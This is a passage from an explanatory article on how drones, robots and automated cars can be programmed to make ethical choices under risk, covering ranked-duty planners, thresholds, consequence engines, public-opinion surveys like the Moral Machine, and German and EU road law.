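They suggest checking the rules against scenarios where people agree on the right answer. For the low-fuel case, they added an empty field, where landing risks no wrong, and varied which sites were available. The model checker confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

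Asking people to approve the rules in advance is not enough, as Dennis and Fisher found with a smart-home program. If there was a fire at night, the program was meant to turn on the lights and evacuate the house. They gave it a value of +10 for people being safe and −1 for having the lights on, because lights use electricity. They also gave it a version of the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. People needed the lights to find their way out, so the program classed the lights as a bad means to a good end and did not evacuate the house. The researchers did not foresee this result, even though each value and rule looked reasonable on its own.

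### A one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone

The ranking works best when the options differ in kind and the numbers are unreliable. La Cour-Harbo thought his estimates of drone risk could be wrong by a factor of ten, but an error that large would not reverse the order of a crowded playground and a power line. An investigator can also see why the agent chose the road without examining weights or an exponent.

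But the agent records only that a plan risks a wrong, not how likely or how bad the result would be. Suppose the road in the low-fuel case is closed. The field with people is large, with one walker at the far edge, and the chance of hitting the walker is one in a million. Landing in the other field is certain to destroy the power line. The gravest wrong risked is rated 5 in the walker's field and 4 in the other, so the agent lands in the other field and destroys the power line.

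Someone who thinks no amount of property is worth a life might accept this result, but destroying a power line can also kill people, for example by cutting power to medical equipment or traffic lights. If the outage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing somebody, the agent has chosen the option a thousand times more likely to cause a death.

Dennis and colleagues give no cut-off below which the planner should leave a remote risk unlabelled, and without one the duty to avoid people can fail to protect anyone. Hardly any landing site has a zero chance of a person being there. If the planner labels every chance, nearly all the sites get a 5 and the agent chooses between them by the lesser wrongs. A school playground at break time and a deserted field would tie at 5. If the aircraft would break a fence in the field (3) but nothing in the playground, the agent would choose the playground.

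Philosophers have the same difficulty with absolute prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses how someone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person should judge an action that has a tiny chance of killing one. A prohibition that covers every such risk would rule out driving to the shops, but one that covers only actions certain to kill would almost never apply.

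The labels also leave out the number of people. A field with one person and a field with a hundred both get a 5 for hitting people, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first.

### Thresholds and what they bring back

A threshold would solve the problem with the walker. The planner could label a plan as risking harm to people only if the chance of hitting someone was above, for example, 1 in 10,000. The walker's field would then no longer get a 5, and the aircraft would land there.

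The planner would then have to estimate the probability of hitting someone, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary. Somebody would also have to choose and justify the threshold.

Small errors can have large effects near the threshold. A site with a 1 in 11,000 chance of hitting someone would have no label for people, while one with a 1 in 9,000 chance would have the most serious label. The agent would destroy a power line to avoid the second risk but not the first, although they differ by only about 2 in 100,000. Above the threshold, the original problem returns. A lawn with a 2 per cent chance of hitting someone and a market with a 90 per cent chance would both have a 5, so the aircraft could crash into the market to avoid a garden shed on the lawn.

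Risks that are each below the threshold can also add up to one above it. If an aircraft could come down in any of ten gardens, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting someone in each, the total chance is about 1 in 2,000, five times the threshold. Philosophers have raised the same objection to thresholds in ethics, because two acts may each be permissible even though doing both is not. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that moral constraints protect individual people, not groups, so it makes sense to consider the risk to each person separately.

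That reply may succeed as a defence of the moral theory, but it gives poor results for a falling aircraft. Suppose the aircraft could come down somewhere in a park with 1,000 people, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of being hit, or in a remote field with a single walker, who has a 1 in 5,000 chance. Only the walker's risk is above the threshold, so the field has a label for people and the park does not. The agent would choose the park, although a landing there would hit 0.05 people on average, 250 times as many as in the field.

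The planner could use several labels instead of one, such as a likely, possible or remote chance of hitting someone. Somebody would then have to decide whether a remote chance of hitting a person ranks above or below the certain destruction of a power line. That decision weighs probability against severity, as a risk calculation does, but on a coarser scale. A planner that can sort sites into these classes already has most of what it needs to compare their expected casualties directly.

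### Simulating the outcomes before filtering the actions

In *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), the robotics researcher Alan Winfield, working with Blum and Liu, gave a robot a consequence engine, a component that simulates each possible action and predicts what would happen to the robot and to people nearby. The engine removes the actions with worse outcomes, and the robot's ordinary controller chooses among the rest.

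*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains the method with a person walking towards a hole. Each outcome has a score for each party: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine allows the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it allows those with the lowest score for the person. The robot may deliberately bump into the person, because a collision scores lower than a fall.

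In the 2014 experiments, small wheeled robots stood in for people. When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot diverted it every time. When two did, the robot saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. In his blog post *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) called the robot a "minimally ethical robot" but did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

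In the 2015 paper, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine so that a model checker could examine it. The new version filters actions first by what happens to people and then by what happens to the robot. They ran it on a simulated grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They could not prove that nobody would fall in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person, but they proved that a person would not fall in if the robot believed the person was in danger and had a safe path to them. Using a second checker, which calculates probabilities, they found that one of the two people never fell in. The other fell in about 72 per cent of the time, mainly because the robot's first move always took it to a far corner.

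They also checked the engine separately, using four actions that could each have any combination of four outcomes. That gives 16 combinations for each action, or 65,536 for all four. In every case, the engine selected an action that put a person in the hole only if all the other actions did too.

Unlike the aircraft agent, the consequence engine weighs both how bad an outcome is and how many people it affects, because it adds up the scores of everyone in a group. This brings back the trade-offs that a ranking avoids. If a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, two collisions (8) count as better than one fall, but three (12) count as worse, so the engine would let one person fall into the hole to stop three others from being bumped.

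The engine also simulates only one future for each action, so it can miss risks entirely. The aircraft agent treats a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone as equal to a certainty, whereas a simulation of the most likely course of events would leave out that chance and even a 40 per cent chance. To account for such risks, the engine would have to simulate many futures for each action, as some car planners do. Dennis and colleagues list other limits, including that the engine considers only one action at a time and so cannot tell when an action will leave the robot with only bad options later.

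### Adding probability to the ranking

Dennis has since worked on this weakness with other colleagues, including Kolker and Fraga Pereira. Their 2025 paper, *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, states that ranked principles like the aircraft agent's assume determinism, meaning that each action has only one possible outcome. The paper instead uses hypothetical retrospection, the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's procedure for judging a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) introduced the computer version for single actions, and the 2025 paper extends it to sequences of actions.

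The software counts an objection to an outcome if the choice led to a wrong that another choice would have avoided, and if that wrong was more likely under the choice made. A bad result from a risk worth taking therefore doesn't count as an objection. The software multiplies each outcome's probability by its number of objections, adds up the results, and picks the choice with the lowest total. It can apply several moral theories, either in order of priority or as equals.

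We can apply this to the walker and the power line by treating "do not hit people" and "do not destroy property" as two yes-or-no theories. If the theories are equal, landing in the walker's field has one objectionable outcome, with a probability of one in a million:

field = 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001

Destroying the power line is certain. It faces two objections, one from each way the other landing could turn out (with the walker hit or not), because the line survives in both:

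power line = 1 × 2 = 2

The software picks the field unless "do not hit people" has priority. In that case, this duty blocks the objections about property, because destroying the power line is safer for people. The total for the power line falls to 0, and the software destroys the line, just as the original agent would. Adding probabilities does not solve the problem as long as one duty has strict priority.

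Treating the duties as equals creates a worse problem. If the chance of hitting the walker were 90 per cent, the total for the field would be 0.9, still less than 2, and the aircraft would land there to save a cable. To get both cases right, the software needs a measure of how much worse it is to hit a person. Kolker and colleagues allow for this by letting a theory assign numerical values to outcomes. But with only one such theory, their formula always picks the option with the best expected value, as a risk calculation does.

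The researchers tested the planner on a dilemma about a diabetic man who has lost his insulin and could steal his neighbour's. On a laptop, the planner took between 52 and 77 milliseconds for each of seven versions of the problem, which used different theories and priorities. The researchers supplied the probabilities in each version, such as a 0.6 chance of dying at each step without insulin, whereas an aircraft would have to estimate its own.

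Other groups have continued to work on both approaches. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to check risk-based ethical decision models. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) return to yes-or-no violations ranked by priority, mainly for language models. Their program compares actions from the highest priority downwards and counts the violations at each level, much as the aircraft agent does. They acknowledge that the priorities only set an order, so a priority of 100 is not twice as important as one of 50. They also write that the guarantee depends on correct labels, and that the method may need thresholds and a way to handle uncertainty. They cite a 2026 study by Ghosh and Smith that uses model checking on a drone whose possible actions are obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

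Drechsler and Plump's program reports a tie instead of breaking it arbitrarily, so that a person can decide or add another rule. A drone with a few seconds of power left cannot wait for that, so its designers have to choose a tie-breaker in advance. If two landing sites both put people at risk, the expected number of people hit is a better tie-breaker than damage to a fence.

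## Which facts about people may count, and can public opinion decide?

If a drone breaks ties between landing sites by counting the people at each, its designer has decided that the number of people matters. Software could also consider people's ages, whether they are riding in the vehicle, whether they broke a traffic rule and whether they are wearing a helmet. Using any of these facts can change who gets hurt, so a designer needs a better reason to use one than a sensor's ability to detect it.

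### The number of people

Suppose a car with failed brakes will hit either five people or one, and each of the six is equally likely to be the one standing alone. If the car always spares the larger group, each person has a 1 in 6 chance of being hit. If it always spares the single person, the chance is 5 in 6. Before knowing where they will stand, all six have reason to prefer that the car spare the larger group.

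Germany's ethics commission on automated driving reasoned similarly. According to *What should AI see?* (2022), the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, because it targets nobody in particular and lowers everyone's risk "in equal measure".

In real traffic, a rule that only counts people would favour a bus over a cyclist almost every time, because cyclists nearly always ride alone and bus passengers seldom do. Weighing the harm to each person as well as the number of people removes much of this bias. If hitting a bus would cause harm of 0.005 to each of 30 passengers, the total is 0.15, far less than the 0.6 that a single cyclist might suffer.

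Counting occupants will often not help the software choose between two cars. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) gives average car occupancy as well below 1.5, so most cars carry only a driver. The software also cannot count the people in another car, although *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) suggests that connected vehicles could exchange this information. If they did, an owner could get more room on the road by making a car report passengers it does not have.

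### Age

A rule might favour children because they have more life ahead of them than adults and are worse at judging traffic. Such a rule also differs from one that favours men or women, because everybody is young at some point and could benefit from it. But people who are already old when the rule begins would face more risk without ever benefiting. The main objection is that a person's claim not to be killed does not weaken with age. German guidelines also forbid distinguishing between people by age.

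Using age would not lead to one consistent choice. Suppose a car must hit one of two people. It has a 0.4 chance of killing a 75-year-old who would otherwise live 10 more years, or a 0.2 chance of killing a 25-year-old who would otherwise live 55 more. The expected loss is 4 years of life if it hits the older person and 11 if it hits the younger. A planner that minimises lost years would hit the older person, while one that minimises deaths would hit the younger.

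Software can use age to predict movement without ranking anyone's life. A car that recognises a child beside a ball can slow down because the child may run into the road. Slowing down usually delays other people by a few seconds and can prevent a collision.

### Passengers and bystanders

A passenger has usually chosen to travel and benefits from the journey, while a pedestrian on the pavement has not agreed to the risk from the car. Goodall concludes in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* that decisions about exposing a person to risk should take account of vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. All three normally favour the pedestrian, but they are less clear for a child in the back seat, who did not choose the trip, or for a driver in another car, who also brings danger to the road.

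People want to protect themselves and their families. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, which examines attitudes in Britain and Japan, raises the question of whether this partiality can be justified. A parent may put their own child first in many situations, but that does not mean a manufacturer may sell that preference as a feature.

Automated cars could favour their passengers even when there is no emergency. Krügel and Uhl describe a Google patent in which a car moves away from a truck, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other side. This would make the automated car's passengers safer but put the people in the small car at greater risk. The patent also considers giving vulnerable road users more room.

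In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys about sacrificing passengers. They recruited about 1,900 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people said it was more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval was 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian, and it rose with the number saved.

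Respondents were much less willing to own such a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each type of car. The median rating was 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers, but 19 for one that would sacrifice them to minimise deaths. Most people therefore wanted others to buy the self-sacrificing car while they rode in the protective one.

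A law could require every car to follow the same rule, but respondents disliked that too. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could delay a safer technology and so cause more deaths than it prevents.

The warning is plausible because dilemmas are rare. Suppose human drivers cause 10,000 deaths a year, automated cars would halve that, and a sacrifice rule would save 10 more people a year. If the rule kept 1 per cent of drivers from switching, it would cause about 50 deaths a year. However, the surveys asked people in 2015 what they would buy, and hardly anyone could ride in a driverless car then. Bonnefon and colleagues did not assume that these attitudes would last. People who ride in robotaxis instead of buying a car may never compare collision policies.

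### People who broke a traffic rule

If a car must endanger either someone crossing on green or someone crossing on red, it seems unfair to endanger the careful person because of the other's decision. The responsibility term in the Munich planner is based on this idea. But the usual penalty for crossing on red is a fine, far milder than a serious injury. Someone may also cross illegally only because the nearest crossing is a kilometre away.

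The weight given to fault matters as much as whether fault counts at all. Suppose a vehicle must hit either a person who obeyed the rules, causing harm of 0.3, or a person who broke them, causing harm of 0.6. If the planner discounts harm to the rule-breaker by more than half, it chooses the collision that causes twice the harm. If it uses fault only to break ties, it still protects the rule-breaker, who would be hurt more.

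The San Francisco crash shows that a traffic violation can be a poor guide to how much protection a person should get. The woman had crossed against a signal, but she was lying in the robotaxi's lane because a human driver had just hit her. A rule that gave less weight to harm to people who cross illegally would have protected her less when she could no longer move.

### The helmet problem

Noah Goodall and the philosopher Patrick Lin have discussed a case in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Suppose hitting the rider with the helmet would cause harm of 0.4, and hitting the other would cause harm of 0.6. A car that minimises expected injury would hit the helmeted rider, who took more care. If the Munich planner had data on helmets, it would make the same choice under each of its three main principles (average risk, equality and worst harm).

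The table shows a rider's own risk in such an emergency, assuming that the car picks at random when both riders would suffer equal harm.

| | Other rider has no helmet | Other rider has a helmet |
|---|---|---|
| This rider has no helmet | 0.30 | 0 |
| This rider has a helmet | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Each rider is safer without a helmet, whatever the other does, so if both thought only about this emergency, neither would wear one. Each would then have a risk of 0.30, instead of the 0.20 they would each have if both wore helmets.

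Riders would still be safer wearing a helmet. If a rider has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an ordinary crash, the helmet lowers the rider's overall risk by 0.0002. If the chance of being in the two-rider emergency is one in a million, the helmet adds at most 0.0000002 to that risk, a thousand times less. The incentive argument is therefore weak, but it is still unfair to hit a rider for wearing a helmet.

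The problem could arise far more often in ordinary driving, when a car chooses how much room to leave. An unhelmeted rider with a 2 in 100,000 chance of being hit has the same risk, 1.2 per 100,000, as a helmeted rider with a 3 in 100,000 chance. A planner that equalised their risks would therefore pass closer to the helmeted rider, and the helmet would no longer make its wearer safer.

Equal risk is thus different from equal treatment, which means using the same injury estimate for both riders. If the car ignores helmets, each rider in the emergency has an even chance of being hit, and the expected harm rises from 0.4 to 0.5, or ten more serious injuries in every 100 such crashes. The extra injuries matter, but they are tolerable if such crashes are rare, because the alternative is to put people at greater risk for taking precautions. Goodall's criteria do not settle the matter, since vulnerability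 favours the rider without a helmet while voluntariness counts against them.

**Safer cars.** For the same reason, a planner that knew crash-test ratings would steer towards the car with better airbags. A planner without ratings could make a similar choice based on mass. Suppose an empty 1,500-kilogram delivery vehicle must hit either a 1,000-kilogram car or a 2,000-kilogram one at a relative speed of 15 metres per second. Under the illustrative injury curve used earlier, the harm to each person would be 0.023 in the lighter car and 0.012 in the heavier one, so the vehicle would hit the heavier car.

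If the automated vehicle carries a passenger, that passenger's harm rises from 0.011 if it hits the lighter car to 0.021 if it hits the heavier one. With one person in each vehicle, the total harm is almost the same whether it hits the lighter car (0.034) or the heavier one (0.033). The owner of the heavier car also has a weaker complaint than the helmeted rider, because extra weight protects the owner partly by endangering other people, while a helmet endangers nobody.

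Drones raise the same problem. A failing drone might be able to reach either a building site where everyone wears a hard hat or a park where nobody does. Ignoring the hard hats when choosing where to land would be fair to the workers, but it would be much harder to defend ignoring roofs, because a roof can prevent nearly all the harm and most people indoors did not go there as a precaution.

A rule of equal treatment must therefore specify which differences between people may count. The Munich planner ignores helmets but distinguishes people in vehicles from people without bodywork around them. One justification for this distinction is that drivers create most of the danger on the road and cyclists cannot protect themselves with bodywork. As *What should AI see?* explains, a European Commission expert group would go further and allow cars to behave differently around vulnerable groups, to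 redress inequalities in who gets hurt today.

### What the Moral Machine measured

The largest survey of opinion on these questions is the Moral Machine, an online game that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 dilemmas. In each dilemma, a car would kill one of two groups of one to five characters, and the visitor chose which.

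The dilemmas varied nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The researchers estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared, averaging over the others.

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Younger characters had a 0.49 higher probability of being spared than older ones, which means visitors chose the younger group about three times in four. Visitors also favoured people crossing legally, women, fit people and people of high status. They only weakly preferred staying on course and sparing pedestrians over passengers.

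Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster contained Latin America, France and some countries France had influenced. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The preference for sparing people crossing legally was about equally strong in all three, although people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of illegal crossing.

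These differences make it hard to derive a universal rule from the results. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of technical, ethical and policy research, also concludes that no single moral framework is universally accepted. It acknowledges that its ethical analysis draws mainly on Western philosophy and English-language scholarship, which limits its relevance to countries such as China and Japan.

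### When people can choose equal treatment

A visitor to the Moral Machine who thought a car should ignore people's sex still had to choose whether it killed the man or the woman. Bigman and Gray argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2020) that this design hid a preference for equality. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose between two groups, while the others could also choose to treat both equally.

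Among those forced to choose, 87.7 per cent saved women over men. When a third option allowed equal treatment of men and women, 97.9 per cent chose it. In a separate study of 993 Americans, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that considered only features such as the number of people over one that also considered age, sex and status.

Awad and colleagues, in their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), objected to the wording because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They wrote that it would have been just as accurate to ask whether cars should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tested a more neutral wording in another study, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, 92.6 per cent still supported ignoring sex, but the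 share choosing the equality option fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. On traffic violations, 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who had set a slider for each factor after playing. The middle position meant treating both groups equally. Most users still favoured humans, larger groups, younger people and people crossing legally. For sex, fitness and social status, the most common answer was equal treatment, although the same users had favoured high-status characters in the game.

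The slider results are weaker evidence than they appear, because each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it. Even so, both sides found that people usually chose equal treatment by sex, fitness and status when they had that option. Age remains in dispute, since about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

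The exchange also provides evidence against Hölzer's suspicion that Paulo and Kirchmair swapped the figures. According to the reply, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question in Bigman and Gray's first study except the one about saving more people, which fits Paulo and Kirchmair's version.

Even if people want equality, that preference doesn't determine which way a car should steer. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) argues that respondents really want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out choosing by sex, but it allows a car to choose at random, to alternate between staying on course and swerving, or to always stay on course, and these rules would kill different people.

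They tested the three rules in dilemmas between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. People mostly preferred impartiality, and they found staying on course more attractive than choosing at random. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, which reviews other surveys, also reports that people prefer staying in the lane and making an emergency stop, even when another action would have a better outcome.

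Staying on course can also be the worst option. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car that will kill a mother and child if it stays on course, but could save the mother by swerving one way or the child by swerving the other. They suggest combining rules, so that the car first excludes the option that kills both and then chooses at random between the other two.

### Certain deaths and small risks

Most of these surveys are about who should die in an unavoidable crash. The German survey described earlier, about a car driving between two other vehicles, covered small risks instead. Krügel and Uhl showed each person in a representative sample of 1,807 one of 29 traffic situations. Respondents could move the car to any of 99 positions, and red bars showed how the chance of hitting each vehicle changed.

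When one neighbouring car held five people and the other held one, respondents shifted the autonomous car towards the emptier one by about a tenth of the available range on average. The shift was not significantly different when they imagined themselves as the passenger. This is compatible with the preference for protective cars that Bonnefon and colleagues found, because accepting a slightly higher risk is much easier than agreeing to die, and because Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, not which car people would buy.

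Respondents gave cyclists only slightly more room than a driver travelling alone, and the difference could be due to chance. But every collision in the survey was fatal, which removed the main reason to give a cyclist more space. The results therefore cannot show how people would divide risk if they knew a cyclist would suffer harm of 0.6 and a driver only 0.2.

In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) extended the question to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries. Most respondents considered both the probability and the severity of an accident instead of only minimising its probability, and their answers were very similar across countries. They agreed much more than respondents to the Moral Machine did, perhaps partly because the survey did not ask about divisive facts such as age and social status. The result therefore does not prove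 that people everywhere agree once the questions use probabilities.

### From a majority to a rule

A machine should not necessarily do something just because most people prefer it. One reason is that the people in a survey may differ from those who will share the road with the machine. Most Moral Machine users who gave their details were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population, the direction and order of nearly all the preferences stayed the same. But reweighting cannot correct for differences the researchers did not measure, such as whether someone cycles to work.

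A rule based on majority opinion also gives the minority no influence on the result. If three-quarters of people would spare the younger person, a car that follows the rule will hit the older one every time.

Majority preferences can also be prejudiced. Moral Machine respondents in countries with greater economic inequality showed a stronger preference for saving high-status characters. A car programmed from their choices would give poor people less protection in the places where they are already worst off. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if Moral Machine forced people to choose between black and white characters. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but few people would want a car to act on it. The status slider results support their point, because users rejected a bias that appeared in their own choices.

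The Moral Machine's questions also assumed knowledge that no car has, because respondents were told exactly who each character was and who would die. Suppose 10 per cent of pedestrians are children, and a car's software recognises 90 per cent of them but also mistakes 10 per cent of adults for children. Only half the people it labels as children would be children. Someone who supports sparing children in a survey has not agreed to a rule that would often protect one adult at another's expense.

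Engineers and philosophers still should not decide alone. Automated cars expose everyone on the street to risk, including people who never ride in one, and they all have a claim to influence how much danger they face. Awad and colleagues also point out that, in practice, even a rule all ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it and stayed away from automated cars. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) quotes Awad as hoping that "public engagement in these sorts of decisions" will become more common.

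The public can reasonably decide how much delay to accept so that cars leave cyclists more room, especially if people are shown realistic probabilities and can choose to treat everyone equally. It has no authority to decide that a homeless person's injury counts for less. Even a vote on passing distances needs a safeguard, because in a town where most people drive, drivers would be deciding how much risk cyclists must bear. A limit on each person's risk that the majority could not vote away would give cyclists some protection.

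## What do laws and regulators require?

Only a constitution, a statute or a regulator can set a limit on risk that the majority cannot overturn by vote. Germany has gone furthest in setting such limits for cars. Its Road Traffic Act bars automated cars from weighing people's lives by personal characteristics. European drone regulators instead use a limit of one expected death per million flight hours, which they apply before takeoff.

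### What the German ethics commission decided

Germany's transport ministry, then known as the BMVI, appointed a 14-member ethics commission on automated driving in 2016. A former constitutional judge led it, and its members included a bishop, a consumer advocate and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's 20 rules appear in the BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

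Rule 5 requires developers to prevent dilemmas, for example by giving vehicles better brakes, programming them to drive defensively or restricting them to manageable roads. Rule 7 requires the software to accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person.

The commission knew that following rule 7 could injure people indirectly, for example by damaging a road tanker or a city's power grid. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases, whereas no car could yet predict indirect injuries. The aircraft agent that would destroy a power line to spare one distant walker has the same weakness.

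Rule 8 covers choices between one human life and another. The commission concluded that nobody can standardise such decisions or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court can consider the circumstances afterwards, but a programmer has to decide before knowing them.

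The commission illustrates this with a car on a hillside road where children are playing. A human driver could choose to drive off a cliff rather than risk the children's lives. In an automated car, a programmer would have made that choice for the passenger, which the commission found hard to reconcile with personal autonomy. Leaving the case out of the program is still a choice, because the car will do something, probably brake in its lane, and the children will bear the risk if it cannot stop in time.

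Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. It allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. It also prohibits people who help create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who have no part in creating them.

The second and third requirements are hard to combine. If a car must hit either one person or five, a program that reduces injuries would hit the one, but the ban on offsetting forbids sacrificing one person to save five. The commission's answer depends on when the choice is made. Before a journey, a program can lower the risk to everyone. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

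The commission follows a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. Once an emergency has begun, the victims are identifiable. The distinction between decisions made before and during an emergency gives a programmer little guidance, because the software that acts in the emergency was written before the journey.

The members also disagreed about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the car can save only some of them. An example might be a car with failed brakes that is heading for six people and can steer to miss either one of them or five. Losing as few lives as possible seemed reasonable to the members, but they reached no consensus and recommended further study.

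### Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act

Germany turned part of this into law in 2021. The law covers cars that can drive without a human driver in an area that the authorities have approved. Under section 1e(2), number 2, such a car must obey the traffic rules and have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce damage.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take account of their importance, and human life has the highest priority.
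3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight them by personal characteristics.

This wording comes from the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021). The government explained that it chose an abstract rule as a framework for programmers because a list of individual dilemmas would always have gaps. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, reports that the same requirements still applied in May 2026.

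The law leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting victims and contains nothing about the number of victims. A car that hits one person instead of five does not weight anyone by a personal characteristic, and it arguably reduces damage. But the government's reasons for the law refer to the constitutional guarantee of human dignity, on which the court based its 2006 judgment. The text of section 1e therefore does not settle whether a car may choose to hit the smaller group.

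It is also unclear how far "personal characteristics" extends. The government's examples are age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. An injury model that gave a frail pedestrian a higher harm value would probably be using physical constitution, even though its purpose was to predict injury. A helmet is not part of a person's constitution, so the ban may not cover taking it into account. Distinguishing a cyclist from a person in a car seems compatible with the law, because the distinction depends on the vehicle.

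The second condition has the same problem with small probabilities as the aircraft agent's ranking. The law does not specify how small a chance of death must be before it no longer counts as endangering a life, so an engineer would have to choose a threshold.

The last two conditions apply only when harm or danger is unavoidable, so they also do not cover most choices about risk in ordinary driving. A car that passes a cyclist with 1.2 metres to spare instead of 1.5 must obey the traffic rules and the general duty to avoid damage, but section 1e does not specify how it should divide the remaining risk between the cyclist and an oncoming driver.

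**Stopping safely.** The law requires a car to put itself into a "minimal-risk state" when it reaches the limits of its abilities or has a fault that affects its driving. In the bill, this state had to give the greatest possible safety to other road users and third parties. The current definition, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages quote, adds the people in the car. It also requires the car to stop in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. The car must refuse any manoeuvre from its remote supervisor that would endanger anybody.

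These duties depend on what the car detects. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged the woman who was underneath it while moving to a safer place to stop. A car in Germany that made the same perception error could also drag someone while apparently following the rule.

A manufacturer has to declare that its vehicle meets all these requirements before the federal motor transport authority approves it. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which parliament last amended in May 2026, sets out the details of approval. An inspector could look through the Munich planner's formulas for a term that depends on age. A neural network that had learned to drive from examples would have no such term to find, so the inspector would have to test whether the car behaved differently around, for example, old and young pedestrians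 moving in the same way.

### The EU, the UN, Britain and the United States

The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) is non-binding advice from an independent expert group. The group doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. It recommended judging that behaviour as part of how the car distributes risk whenever it drives, with the aim of making roads safer and protection more equal. This advice covers the cyclist on an ordinary street, a case section 1e leaves open, but it does not set how much risk each person may bear.

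The EU's binding Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated driving systems. Its ban on weighting people by personal characteristics is similar to the German one. It also prohibits ranking the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside. A car that always saved its own passengers first would therefore not comply, but the regulation does not specify how to compare a small risk to a passenger with a larger one to a pedestrian.

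Manufacturers also have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The regulation, as adopted in 2022, suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), but lets manufacturers use other measures. As of May 2026, the EU allowed approval only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. The Commission said in 2022 that this limit would let it gain experience before setting rules for larger numbers.

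The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping lets a car swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic assumes that a vehicle has a driver, but the German government reads it as allowing driverless cars if a person inside or outside the vehicle can switch the system off. Neither the regulation nor the convention provides a way to compare one person's injury with another's.

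Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall. The Act itself has no rule for choosing between victims. A careful and competent driver is a useful standard for how early to brake, but it is less helpful in a dilemma, where two equally careful drivers might make different choices.

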